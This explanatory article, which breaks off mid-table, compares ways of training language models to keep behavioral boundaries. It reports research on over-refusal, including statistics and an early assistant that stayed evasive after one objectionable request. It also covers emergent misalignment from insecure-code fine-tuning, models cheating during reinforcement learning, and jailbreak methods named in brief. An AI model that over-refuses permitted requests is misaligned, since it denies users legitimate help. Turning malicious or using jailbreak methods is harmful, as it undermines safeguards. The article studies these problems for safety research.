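# Whether language models learn behavioral boundaries better from corrected or penalized mistakes

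## Behavioral boundaries and the ways to train them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting text, and some of that text is abusive or dangerous. Developers therefore train the models further to answer most requests and to decline or limit their help with a few. A model's behavioral boundary is the line between what it should and should not do in response to a request.

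Much of this further training uses mistakes. Developers can replace a bad answer with a better one, lower the probability of the bad one, compare the two, or explain what is wrong with the bad one. Many training recipes combine these methods, but the methods differ in how they change a model's probabilities and in how they fail.

### How a model assigns probabilities to answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. For a request x and an answer y of T tokens, the probability of the whole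 answer is the product of the steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how close a model is to refusing, even when its actual reply is a helpful one. The measure is the sum of the probabilities the model gives to each of a list of stock refusals, such as "I cannot". Each refusal's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a refusal of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36.

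Training changes the network's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute its scores. A loss function measures how far the current probabilities are from what the developer wants, and each training step adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of chosen example answers, the loss is high when the model gives the example a low probability. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe the push on each token's score as the gap between its current probability and its target. If the example's next token has a probability of 0.2, its score gets an upward push proportional to 0.8. Every other token's score gets a downward push proportional to that token's probability, so the most likely alternatives are pushed down the most.

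A language model uses the same parameters for every request, so training it on one request changes its answers to others. Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that reads handwritten digits. A training step on a picture of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for pictures that look similar, including some 9s. In language models, training on one answer or request likewise affects similar ones. This means developers don't have to train on every harmful request separately, but training on a harmful request can also change the model's answer to a harmless one.

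### What a behavioral boundary looks like

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document about intended behavior, requires models to follow the instructions of users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a limited, safe answer. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the document illustrates its principles with short examples, often a hard request near a decision boundary with one compliant and one non-compliant answer. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer starts on the plan, while the non-compliant one first asks the user to address ethical concerns, so an answer can also violate the spec by being too cautious.

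Written rules don't settle every case. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the AI company Anthropic sets a few "hard constraints" on especially high-stakes behavior because fixed rules are predictable and testable. It also warns that such rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated.

Developers can draw a behavioral boundary between requests or between answers. Older safety training taught models to comply with good requests and refuse bad ones. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), who work at OpenAI, show that this approach can be brittle. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused outright when the wording was a little more suspicious.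 They propose drawing the line between answers instead, so that a model may help with any part of a request that it can safely address.

### Why good examples may leave the boundary undefined

A classic result in learning theory suggests why a model shown only good answers might never learn where good answers end. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) describes Gold's study of a learner that sees valid sentences one after another and must eventually identify the language they come from. Gold showed that positive examples alone are not enough for most classes of languages. The problem arises when one candidate language contains another. Suppose the candidates are one infinite language and every finite set of sentences. A learner that always guesses the smallest set that fits will never arrive at the infinite language. If it instead guesses the infinite language when the true one is finite, only a sentence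 marked as invalid could expose the error.

Producing valid sentences is easier, since the learner only has to stay within a safe part of the language. By analogy, a model could answer ordinary requests well for a long time even if its training never settled how it should handle unusual ones.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, extend the argument to detecting false statements. They prove that a detector trained only on correct statements can succeed in the long run exactly when the learner in Gold's problem can, which rules out most collections of languages. If the detector also sees labeled incorrect statements, it can succeed for every countable collection.

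It is less clear how far this applies in practice, because the proofs concern a detector that must eventually be exactly right in the worst case, and they leave out requests. Fine-tuning on good answers also provides some negative information, because probabilities add up to one, so making the example more likely makes other answers less likely overall. But this applies to harmful answers and clumsy, harmless ones alike, and the example doesn't show which are forbidden. The theorems require information about what lies beyond the boundary, but they don't favor penalties as its source, since a label, a pair of answers or an explanation can also provide it.

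The choice of good examples also matters. *DataRx* (2026) finds that safety examples built on requests that expose a model's weaknesses give a stronger corrective signal than examples built on requests it already refuses. Another example of a refusal the model would have made anyway teaches it little about where the boundary is.

### One request and four answers

The training methods are easier to compare on a borderline request, such as a user asking which strategies car thieves find most effective. Yuan and colleagues mention this kind of question, for which OpenAI's policy permits a broad overview of commonly known methods but no detailed help. Suppose a model, before any safety training, divides its probability among four answers.

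| Answer | Content | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Step-by-step instructions for stealing a particular car | 0.50 |
| Blunt refusal | "I can't help with that," and nothing more | 0.30 |
| Safe and helpful answer | An overview of common methods and how owners can guard against them | 0.15 |
| Nonsense | A phrase repeated without end | 0.05 |

The figures are invented. A real model spreads its probability over an enormous number of answers, so each row stands for a group of similar answers. The aim of training is to move the 0.50 to a better row, preferably the third.

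**Labeling** keeps the theft instructions in the training data but marks them as bad. Training then raises the probability of the instructions after that mark. When the model is used, the developer supplies the mark for good text instead, and the probability of the instructions falls from 0.50 only to the extent that the model has learned to associate them with the bad mark. A model can fail to learn this association. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on insecure code wrapped in warnings later produced such code at rates statistically indistinguishable from those of models fine-tuned on the code directly.

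**Rewriting** replaces the instructions with the overview and applies SFT to the result. The overview's probability rises from 0.15, and the probabilities of the other three answers fall to compensate. The harmful answer becomes less likely only because the overview becomes more likely, and the blunt refusal also becomes less likely for that reason.

**Unlikelihood training** adds a loss for each token of the harmful answer, and the loss is larger when the model gives that token a higher probability. The harmful answer's probability falls from 0.50 and the other answers' total probability rises by the same amount, but the loss does not determine which of them gain. Most of the increase might go to the blunt refusal or to the nonsense.

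**A preference pair** contains two answers to one request, one marked better and the other worse. Here the overview would be the better answer and the theft instructions the worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO) widens the gap in probability between them, relative to a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Ren and Sutherland write that SFT teaches a model "what to do", while many preference methods also teach it "what not to do". Because DPO rewards a wider gap, its loss can improve while the overview becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the instructions falls faster. Researchers call this fall in the better answer's probability likelihood displacement.

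**Reinforcement learning** starts from answers that the current model produces, which makes it on-policy. At first, about half of these answers would be theft instructions. A grader, often another model, gives each answer a number called a reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Yuan and colleagues multiply a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. The theft instructions get a reward of zero, however helpful they are, because their safety score is zero. Nonsense is safe but unhelpful, so it gets almost nothing. The blunt refusal gets a low reward and the overview a high one. Many versions of reinforcement learning compare each reward with the average for the same request. In those versions, a blunt refusal can become more likely early on, when most other answers are harmful, and less likely again once good answers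 are common.

### Corrected and penalized mistakes

A *corrected* mistake is a bad answer that training replaces with a better answer to the same request. A *penalized* mistake is a bad answer that training makes less likely, through the loss or a low reward. Rewriting only corrects mistakes, unlikelihood training only penalizes them, and labeling does neither. A preference pair does both, since it penalizes one answer and promotes another. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the difference between SFT and DPO to the "intentional negative gradient" that DPO adds to push the model away from an answer.

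Practical training methods combine these techniques in different ways. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) test a method called Safe Unlearning, whose loss has separate terms for making a harmful answer less likely, making a refusal of the same request more likely, and preserving helpful answers to harmless requests. They include the last term because a model trained only on harmful requests may start to refuse harmless ones. Their version of DPO also includes this term, so their "DPO" results are for DPO combined with ordinary fine-tuning on good conversations. In the pipeline Yuan and colleagues describe, a judge model first filters out unsafe answers, the model then goes through SFT on the good ones, and penalties are added only during reinforcement learning.

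The content of the correction matters too. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the better answer to a harmful request is always a refusal with reasons. A refusal suits a request for bomb instructions, but training on one for the question about car thieves would reinforce the behavior in the second row of the table and would not make the model more likely to give the overview. So if correction performs poorly with such data, the cause may be the use of refusals as corrections.

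### What researchers measure

*Attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests, often disguised, that get a harmful answer. The disguises, known as jailbreaks, range from role-play scripts to text that a program revises until the model answers. The rate depends heavily on the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested a Llama-3.1 model with only its maker's safety training. It answered 20% of plainly worded harmful requests, and 91% when the attacker wrote the first words of its reply.

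*Over-refusal* means refusing harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. Lu and colleagues give the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. A common test, XSTest, includes 250 harmless requests like this.

Performance on *unseen requests* shows whether a model applies what it learned to requests it wasn't trained on. Zhang and colleagues split 200 harmful requests in half, trained on one half and tested on both. *General ability* means everything the training wasn't supposed to change. Researchers often check it with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, or MT-Bench, in which another model grades conversations.

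A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. On unseen requests, 78% of attacks by AutoDAN, an automatic jailbreak method, still succeeded against Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama-3.1, while none succeeded against the model trained with a strong setting of DPO. But the DPO model refused 35.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 4.4% for the fine-tuned model. MMLU, which measures general ability, would not have revealed these differences, since the fine-tuned model scored 67.7 and the DPO model 67.6.

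Spillover between similar requests explains much of the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. The share of safe responses to harmful requests rose above 90% for the two larger models, and refusals of harmless look-alikes passed 20%. The researchers also found that training on harmful requests or their look-alikes strongly affected responses to the other throughout. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes the outcome as a broader refusal boundary that includes harmless requests that share surface wording with harmful ones.

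Strengthening a penalty can make the same model resist more attacks but also refuse more safe requests. In *TRACE* (2026), a stronger penalty setting cut the success rate of attacks spread over several turns of conversation from 31.32% to 23.63%, while refusals of safe requests rose from 12.15% to 47.52%.

The pattern disappears across different models. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests (r = −0.032). Qwen-2.5-7B had rates under 1% for both on one benchmark. Airavata, a model from India, refused 40.70% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones. The two findings are compatible because pushing one model harder in one direction may make it worse in the other, while models that start from different data and training can be better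 or worse on both. Two different models graded the answers. They largely agreed on over-refusal but differed substantially on what counted as harmful compliance, so small gaps in attack success between studies deserve some caution.

Developers of the newest models face the same trade-off. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in a set of cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more. For Claude Opus 5, it reported high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

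## Labeling mistakes and keeping them in the training data

Ordinary training teaches a model to recognize a kind of text by teaching it to write that text. Labeling is meant to separate these two skills. A model trained on thousands of insults labeled as bad can learn what an insult looks like, and when people use the model, the developer asks it only for text labeled good.

Models seem to need training on bad text to recognize it. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) worked with OLMo 1B, a small open model whose makers had filtered its training data for toxic text. They trained it on another 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit documents that had failed the filter, and tested how well a simple classifier could use the model's internal activations to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. The classifier improved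 only when the training included the toxic sentences from Reddit as well as the harmless ones. But ordinary training on the toxic sentences also made the model write much more toxic text, which labeling is supposed to prevent.

### How conditional training works

The main form of labeling is conditional training. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applied it to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text from the web and other sources.

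A program splits each document into segments (sentences for prose, lines for computer code), and an automatic scorer grades each one. For toxicity, the scorer was a classifier that estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic. Segments that score well enough to pass a threshold get a special "good" token in front of them, and the others get a "bad" token. The model trains on the labeled documents in the usual way. To generate text, the developer puts the "good" token first and lets the model continue.

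For a document with segments x₁ to xₙ and labels c₁ to cₙ, training maximizes

log P(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

This is the ordinary pretraining objective, applied to a document with labels in it. It splits into two sums:

Σ log P(cᵢ | everything before it) + Σ log P(xᵢ | cᵢ and everything before it)

The second sum teaches the model what kind of text follows each label, while the first teaches it to predict the labels themselves. When generating text, the model could therefore write the "bad" token after a few good sentences and continue with a toxic one. Korbak and colleagues prevented this by setting that token's probability to zero during generation.

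Conditional training doesn't have to make a bad answer less likely overall. In the invented car-thief example, the model gave the theft instructions a probability of 0.50. Suppose the two labels are equally common, and the model learns to give the instructions a probability of 0.98 after the "bad" label and 0.02 after the "good" one. The average is still 0.50, but if a developer always supplies the "good" label, the probability of the instructions is 0.02.

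Labeling individual segments worked much better than labeling whole documents. Leaving 1% of sentences unlabeled slightly improved the model's general ability and barely worsened its behavior.

### How labeling compared with filtering and penalties

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining and four other methods. Filtering deleted the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training the same. Unlikelihood training penalized every token of the bad segments and treated the good ones normally. The last two methods, both from reinforcement learning, gave more weight to segments with better scores, and both performed rather poorly.

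All the models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, both tiny numbers by current standards. The researchers set three tasks: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows a style guide. They measured behavior by scoring 4,096 samples from each model. They measured general ability with standard tests and by how closely each model's predictions matched those of GPT-3, a much larger model.

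Conditional training cut average toxicity from 0.0141 to 0.0011. In each of the three tasks, no other method beat it on both behavior and similarity to GPT-3, which was true of no other method. Filtering came first or second on behavior in every task and beat conditional training on code style, but it lost more general ability than any other method on the personal information and code style tasks. Still, filtering did better than conditional training on a test of whether the model could write working programs.

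Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity substantially but barely improved the other two behaviors. The researchers also had another model write prompts to provoke bad text, over ten rounds. The most effective prompts drew an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model, 0.16 from the conditional one and 0.008 from the unlikelihood one. But the unlikelihood model was the least resistant of all when the prompts targeted personal information.

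The effect of unlikelihood training on ability also varied by task. The model trained against toxicity did very badly at predicting the last word of a passage, while the one trained against personal information matched ordinary pretraining. On the programming test, unlikelihood training had the lowest scores throughout. In this experiment, the penalty protected best against toxicity, but only with serious damage to the model's ability.

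Labels worked better when the model saw them from the start of training. On a measure of leaked personal information, where lower is better, a conditionally pretrained model scored 0.0013, while an ordinary model fine-tuned with feedback on 1.6 billion tokens scored 0.0018. A fine-tuned model leaked as much after one round of hostile prompts as the conditionally pretrained one did after ten.

The results are limited as evidence about behavioral boundaries. The same scorers labeled the training data and graded the samples, so a low score partly shows that a model learned to satisfy a particular classifier. The hostile prompts also grew more effective against every method, with no sign of a plateau after ten rounds. The models only continued text and never had to decide whether to answer a request.

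### Labels in later pretraining experiments

More recent work has used larger models and different labels, including labels that aren't judgments of the text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained on documents labeled with their source, such as a website's address. When the researchers put Wikipedia's address in front of a prompt, these models wrote less toxic text. A standard model also improved, but by less, so training on the labels helped.

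Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, marked harmful passages in the training data of models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scattered a single warning tag through each harmful passage, at 5% of the positions, and used no "good" label. The models thus learned to predict the tag wherever text was becoming harmful. During generation, a search procedure uses these predictions to filter the output. It keeps several possible continuations and checks how likely the tag is to come next in each. It then discards the half where the tag is most likely and proceeds with the most probable of the remaining continuations.

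The researchers tested whether this protection survives later training on harmless data, in this case math problems. After that training, a model with tags in its pretraining data answered about 8% of harmful requests, while a model that saw the tags only during fine-tuning answered about 30%. The tags may not explain the whole gap, because the full recipe, which had an attack success rate of 8.4%, also added rewritten harmful text, refusals and moral lessons to the pretraining data. Without the tags, those additions lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%.

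A follow-up study suggests that tags help most when the developer uses them to guide generation. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same recipe but introduced it at the start of pretraining, 20% of the way through or 60% of the way through. The earliest start generally gave the safest answers with the tag-guided search, but with ordinary generation, models usually did better if they first trained on safe text alone for a while. The earliest start also made it easiest to distinguish harmful from harmless text using the models' internal activations, especially when the data included tags.

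Models that had seen the tags earlier refused slightly more harmless requests when they used the search, although more of the answers they did give were helpful. Models that started later also saw less rewritten and refusal data, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of timing. But the safest models weren't simply the ones that saw the most of this data.

### Warnings in fine-tuning data

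Chain of Hindsight, a method that Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel introduced in 2023, uses labels in fine-tuning. It puts a worse and a better answer to the same request into one training text, preceded by phrases such as "a bad answer is" and "a good answer is". The model trains on the whole sequence, with no loss term that penalizes the bad answer. After training, the prompt combines the user's request with the phrase for a good answer. The labels are ordinary words whose meaning the model has already partly learned, and it can compare the two answers directly because they appear in the same text.

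Ordinary words can also fail badly as labels. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B (about 3 billion parameters) on code with security flaws. Some training sets wrapped the code in warnings such as "DO NOT USE". Enkhbayar then asked each fine-tuned model to write new programs that could easily contain such flaws.

| Added to the fine-tuning data | Outputs with insecure code |
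|---|---|
| Nothing (model before fine-tuning) | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws in prose | 33.3% |
| Passing mentions in fiction or news | 23.3% |
| Extra secure code | 10.0% |

The warnings made little difference. Every output from the model trained on them contained a warning, and the model had learned to follow it with insecure code, as in its training data.

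This small experiment by one author tested only code, on models of up to 3 billion parameters. All the rates in the table are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests 30 outputs per condition, of which 23 were insecure with warnings and 25 without. A sample that small can't rule out moderate protection from the warnings, but the results do show that the warnings didn't bring the rate close to the original 16.7%.

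Enkhbayar also looked for a cause inside a different model, Gemma-2-2B. A feature associated with running code was about equally active for insecure code with or without a warning, and far less active for secure code. Enkhbayar concludes that the model does not separate describing a flaw from producing one. This evidence is weaker than the behavioral result, because the outputs with and without warnings contain the same insecure code, so we would expect similar activations.

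### Whether labels need a "good" counterpart

A defender of labeling could reply that Enkhbayar left out half of the method. In conditional training, the model generates text after a "good" label and is blocked from writing the "bad" one. Enkhbayar's training data had no "good" label, and nothing stopped the model from writing the warning itself. Once it had written the warning, insecure code was the correct prediction. The warning appeared in every output, which fits this explanation well.

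Enkhbayar tried 15 different instructions when using the trained model. Telling the model to write secure code or to act as a security expert had no effect. These instructions resemble a "good" label, but the training data had never paired them with secure code, whereas Korbak and colleagues put their "good" token before good text throughout training. Their failure is therefore stronger evidence against adding a label after training than against conditional training. One instruction, which told the model that its training might be compromised, cut insecure code to zero.

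Other experiments show that the reply is too strong, because a "bad" label can work without a "good" one. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a set of answers, half in Spanish and half in French. They added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each request in the Spanish half. Although the Spanish answers stayed in the training data, the model reliably answered in French when it was later tested without any instruction.

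The method also worked on more worrying traits. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and removed it for testing, which greatly reduced the effect. For insecure code, an instruction telling the model that the code it writes often has a subtle error also worked. A similarly worded instruction that mentioned no error failed, as did a meaningless string of characters. But the models trained with the "malicious, evil" instruction still wrote insecure code when it was removed. As in Enkhbayar's result, the label limited how far the training generalized but left the specific habit in place. Tan and colleagues suggest that this may be because the instruction described general malice and not the coding habit.

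The researchers attribute the method's effect to how surprising each example is to the model. Fine-tuning pushes hardest on tokens to which the model gives a low probability. Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 0.2 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The instruction then shrinks the upward push from 0.8 to 0.1, so the example does much less to make the model speak Spanish in general. If this is right, a label must mean something to the model before training starts. To test this, the researchers taught a model to associate "You are Bob" with Spanish. The phrase worked as a label only after the model had learned the association.

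Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) turns the idea into a rule for choosing labels. A developer tries several instructions on the model before training and picks the one that most reliably produces the bad behavior. When the model is in use, the developer can optionally add an instruction not to behave that way.

The position of the label may explain why these results differ from Enkhbayar's. Tan and colleagues put the label in the developer-controlled instructions that come before a conversation. Enkhbayar's warnings were part of the text that the model learned to write, so the model could generate them itself. The reply is right that something has to keep the "bad" label out when the model is in use, but leaving it out of the instructions can be enough.

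Keeping the label out of prompts is harder when users can type it. Tan and colleagues' models still became broadly misaligned when given an instruction saying that they write insecure code. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) lists other problems found in 2026. Labeling gives only partial protection when a model learns to cheat during reinforcement learning. Statements that look like the training label can set off the bad behavior, even when they mean the opposite. Some researchers have responded by adding a secret password to the label so that a developer can block it.

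### Deleting the bad text instead

Wang and colleagues object to control tokens because a model trained with them learns to write the bad text. Anyone who can supply the "bad" token could then prompt the model for that text, and a developer who publishes the model's weights can't prevent this. Wang and colleagues don't test this attack, but the concern follows directly from the training objective, which rewards the model for accurately predicting bad text after the "bad" label. Deleting the bad text from the training data avoids the problem.

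However, deleting harmful text from the training data can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. When Maini and colleagues pretrained a model on only the safest text, attacks on it succeeded 43.8% of the time after fine-tuning on math, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on everything. Sam and colleagues found that, before any fine-tuning, models trained only on safe text were the least safe under ordinary generation. These models also answered fewer questions on a trivia test (6.0%, compared with 12.7% for models that had rewritten and labeled text from the start). The safety results may be poor because a model that wasn't trained on harmful text hasn't learned to treat it differently.

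Deletion works better when the harm depends on specialized knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data. Their models resisted attempts to teach them this knowledge for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't teach it to them either.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering individual tokens removed as much of this knowledge as filtering whole documents, with less damage to other abilities. The effect grew with scale, and for their largest models, learning the subject from filtered data took about 7,000 times as much computing power. They could still train the models to behave appropriately on medical questions, so a model doesn't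 always need detailed knowledge of a subject to learn how to respond to questions about it.

These findings are compatible because they concern different harms. A model can write an insult with very little knowledge, and removing insults from its training data mainly makes it worse at recognizing them. Instructions for making a pathogen require facts that a model can't easily work out.

Wang and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the bad text in the training data but doesn't reward the model for predicting it. The model still uses the bad tokens to predict the harmless text that follows. In one test, they fine-tuned models on facts about invented authors and tried to keep the authors' names out of the answers. Ordinary training produced names in 34.3% of answers. Ignoring the loss on the names cut this to 4.1%, but the share of fully correct answers fell from 28.2% to 20.8%. Penalizing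 the names with an unlikelihood loss reduced them further, to 1.5%, with 22.3% of answers fully correct. In the toxicity experiment, both methods made toxic text easier to recognize than ordinary training did, while producing much less of it. But the penalty made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, while ignoring the loss did not.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot deleted material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. Most of the new hacking ability therefore remained, probably because finding and exploiting flaws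 depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve.

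## Replacing mistakes with corrected answers

The main argument for correcting mistakes is that it shows the model what to do instead, by giving it a good reply to a harmful request. Labeling or deleting bad text changes how the model handles such text but doesn't provide that example.

### How models learned to be evasive

Anthropic's early assistants show what can go wrong when training data mostly identifies bad answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), paid workers chatted with language models and chose between two replies at each turn. Workers with ordinary tasks chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke harmful behavior and chose the more harmful reply, so their conversations got worse as they went on. The researchers used both sets of choices to train a preference model, which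 predicts how people would rank two replies, and used its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Bai and colleagues wanted to explore bad behavior thoroughly, but they warn that the resulting data is "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior". When a worker picks the worse of two replies, the other may be only slightly better, and in a conversation that is already going badly, it will rarely explain the problem and offer safe help. A model can do better than most of the harmful replies by giving a stock refusal.

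The resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up from the same company, attributes this mainly to the workers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. It adds that asking them to pick the more harmful reply may have contributed. So the evasiveness isn't purely a failure of penalties, since graders who preferred thoughtful replies might have prevented it. But graders can only prefer a thoughtful reply if the model sometimes writes one, and the paper's new method was designed to produce such replies.

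### Critique, revision and fine-tuning

Constitutional AI starts with a model that usually complies with harmful requests because it was trained only to be helpful. Developers write a short list of principles, the "constitution", and the model uses them to correct its own replies.

In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app for doing so. The model then gets a fixed prompt to identify ways in which its reply is harmful, unethical or illegal. Its critique is that the hack would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. The model then gets another prompt to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and in the revision it advises against the hack for those two reasons. The training data pairs the user's request with this revision and leaves out the bad reply and the critique.

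Bai and colleagues applied this procedure to 182,831 harmful requests, of which people had written 42,496 and a model the rest. A program picked one of 16 principles at random for each critique, and the model revised each reply four times. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, together with the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary requests. For a harmful request, the loss is

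−log P(revision | request)

The original harmful reply doesn't appear in this loss. A developer could instead use both replies as a preference pair for DPO.

The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Later revisions kept raising the replies' harmlessness scores from a preference model but lowered their helpfulness scores. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and large models wrote equally harmless revisions without them, although smaller models did better with them. The final training data left the critiques out, so this finding applies to how to write a correction, not to whether a model should train on the reasons for it.

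### Revisions compared with reinforcement learning

The second stage of Constitutional AI is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful request, and another model picks the less harmful one according to a principle. A preference model learns from these choices and from human judgments of helpfulness, and its scores become the rewards.

Bai and colleagues had workers compare the models in open-ended conversations. The model trained only on revisions was more harmless than the helpful-only model, but less harmless than an earlier kind of assistant trained with human feedback on both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was also less helpful than either. After the reinforcement learning stage, the model was significantly more harmless than all three and almost never evasive.

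This result favors combining correction with rewards, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards. The second stage also used about 965,000 additional requests and started from the model already trained on revisions. The workers were told to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, which put the earlier assistant at a disadvantage.

The researchers saw the revision stage mainly as preparation for reinforcement learning. That training can only strengthen replies that the model sometimes produces, and a model that nearly always complies gives the grader few good replies to reward. Fine-tuning on revisions makes good replies common from the start. But when reinforcement learning went on too long, the model became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful requests.

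### Corrections in the model's own words

In 2026, researchers revived self-correction for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The training that improves a model's reasoning can weaken its earlier safety training, and restoring safety often makes the reasoning worse, a loss researchers call the safety tax.

One cause may be that a different model wrote the corrections. The SafeChain method fine-tunes a small model on safe answers from DeepSeek-R1, which has 685 billion parameters. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and the model's average score on four reasoning tests fell from 45.0% to 39.9%. The small model had to learn DeepSeek-R1's style of reasoning along with the safe behavior.

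ThinkSafe has the model write its own corrections:

1. The developer collects harmful and harmless requests.
2. Before each harmful request, a program inserts an instruction: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The model then writes its reasoning and an answer.
3. The model answers the harmless requests without any instruction.
4. A separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, discards unsafe answers.
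5. The model trains on the remaining answers with the instruction removed.

This is a form of self-distillation, which trains a model to match the predictions it makes when given extra help. The method assumes that the model can still recognize a harmful request but usually complies out of a habit of following instructions.

Lee and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for using the model's own words. It relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities r is from another set p:

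KL(r ‖ p) = Σ r(y) log(r(y) / p(y))

The sum runs over all answers y, and the result is zero when the two sets are identical. Let p be the model's original probabilities for answers to a request, and let α be the total probability of the answers that the classifier accepts. Let p⁺ be what remains after deleting the other answers and dividing by α. Then for any r that contains only accepted answers,

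KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The first term is the same for every r, and the second is zero only when r equals p⁺. So the smallest change that makes the model safe keeps its own safe answers in their original proportions. A different model's answers generally require a larger change.

But the smallest change isn't necessarily the best correction. In the car-thief example, the safe answers have a total probability of 0.50. Deleting the theft instructions and rescaling gives the blunt refusal 0.60, the overview 0.30 and the nonsense 0.10, with a divergence of 0.69. Training the model to always give the overview has a divergence of 1.90, but most users would prefer the result. The refusal instruction also changes the proportions of the safe answers, probably in favor of refusals. The researchers guarantee that ThinkSafe changes the model less than an outside teacher does, but only if this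 distortion is small enough.

The instruction is still necessary in practice. Lee and colleagues sampled five answers per request without it and kept a request only if all five were safe. A request that the model answers safely half the time has about a 3% chance of passing this filter, so the data consists mostly of requests the model already handled well. Training on this data made Qwen3-8B slightly worse. *DataRx* found the same weakness in safety examples that don't expose a model's mistakes.

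### Self-written corrections compared with rewards

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same request, and here each group had eight answers. The reward was Llama Guard's estimate that the answer was safe, plus a bonus for correctly formatted reasoning, so GRPO trained the model without corrected answers.

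The researchers also tested an on-policy version of self-distillation, in which the model keeps writing new answers during training and learns to match a copy of itself that is given the refusal instruction. The "ThinkSafe + KL" variant trains the model to match the original model's full next-token probabilities on harmless requests, instead of only the tokens the original model sampled.

| Qwen3-0.6B | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning average (higher is better) | Hours |
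|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
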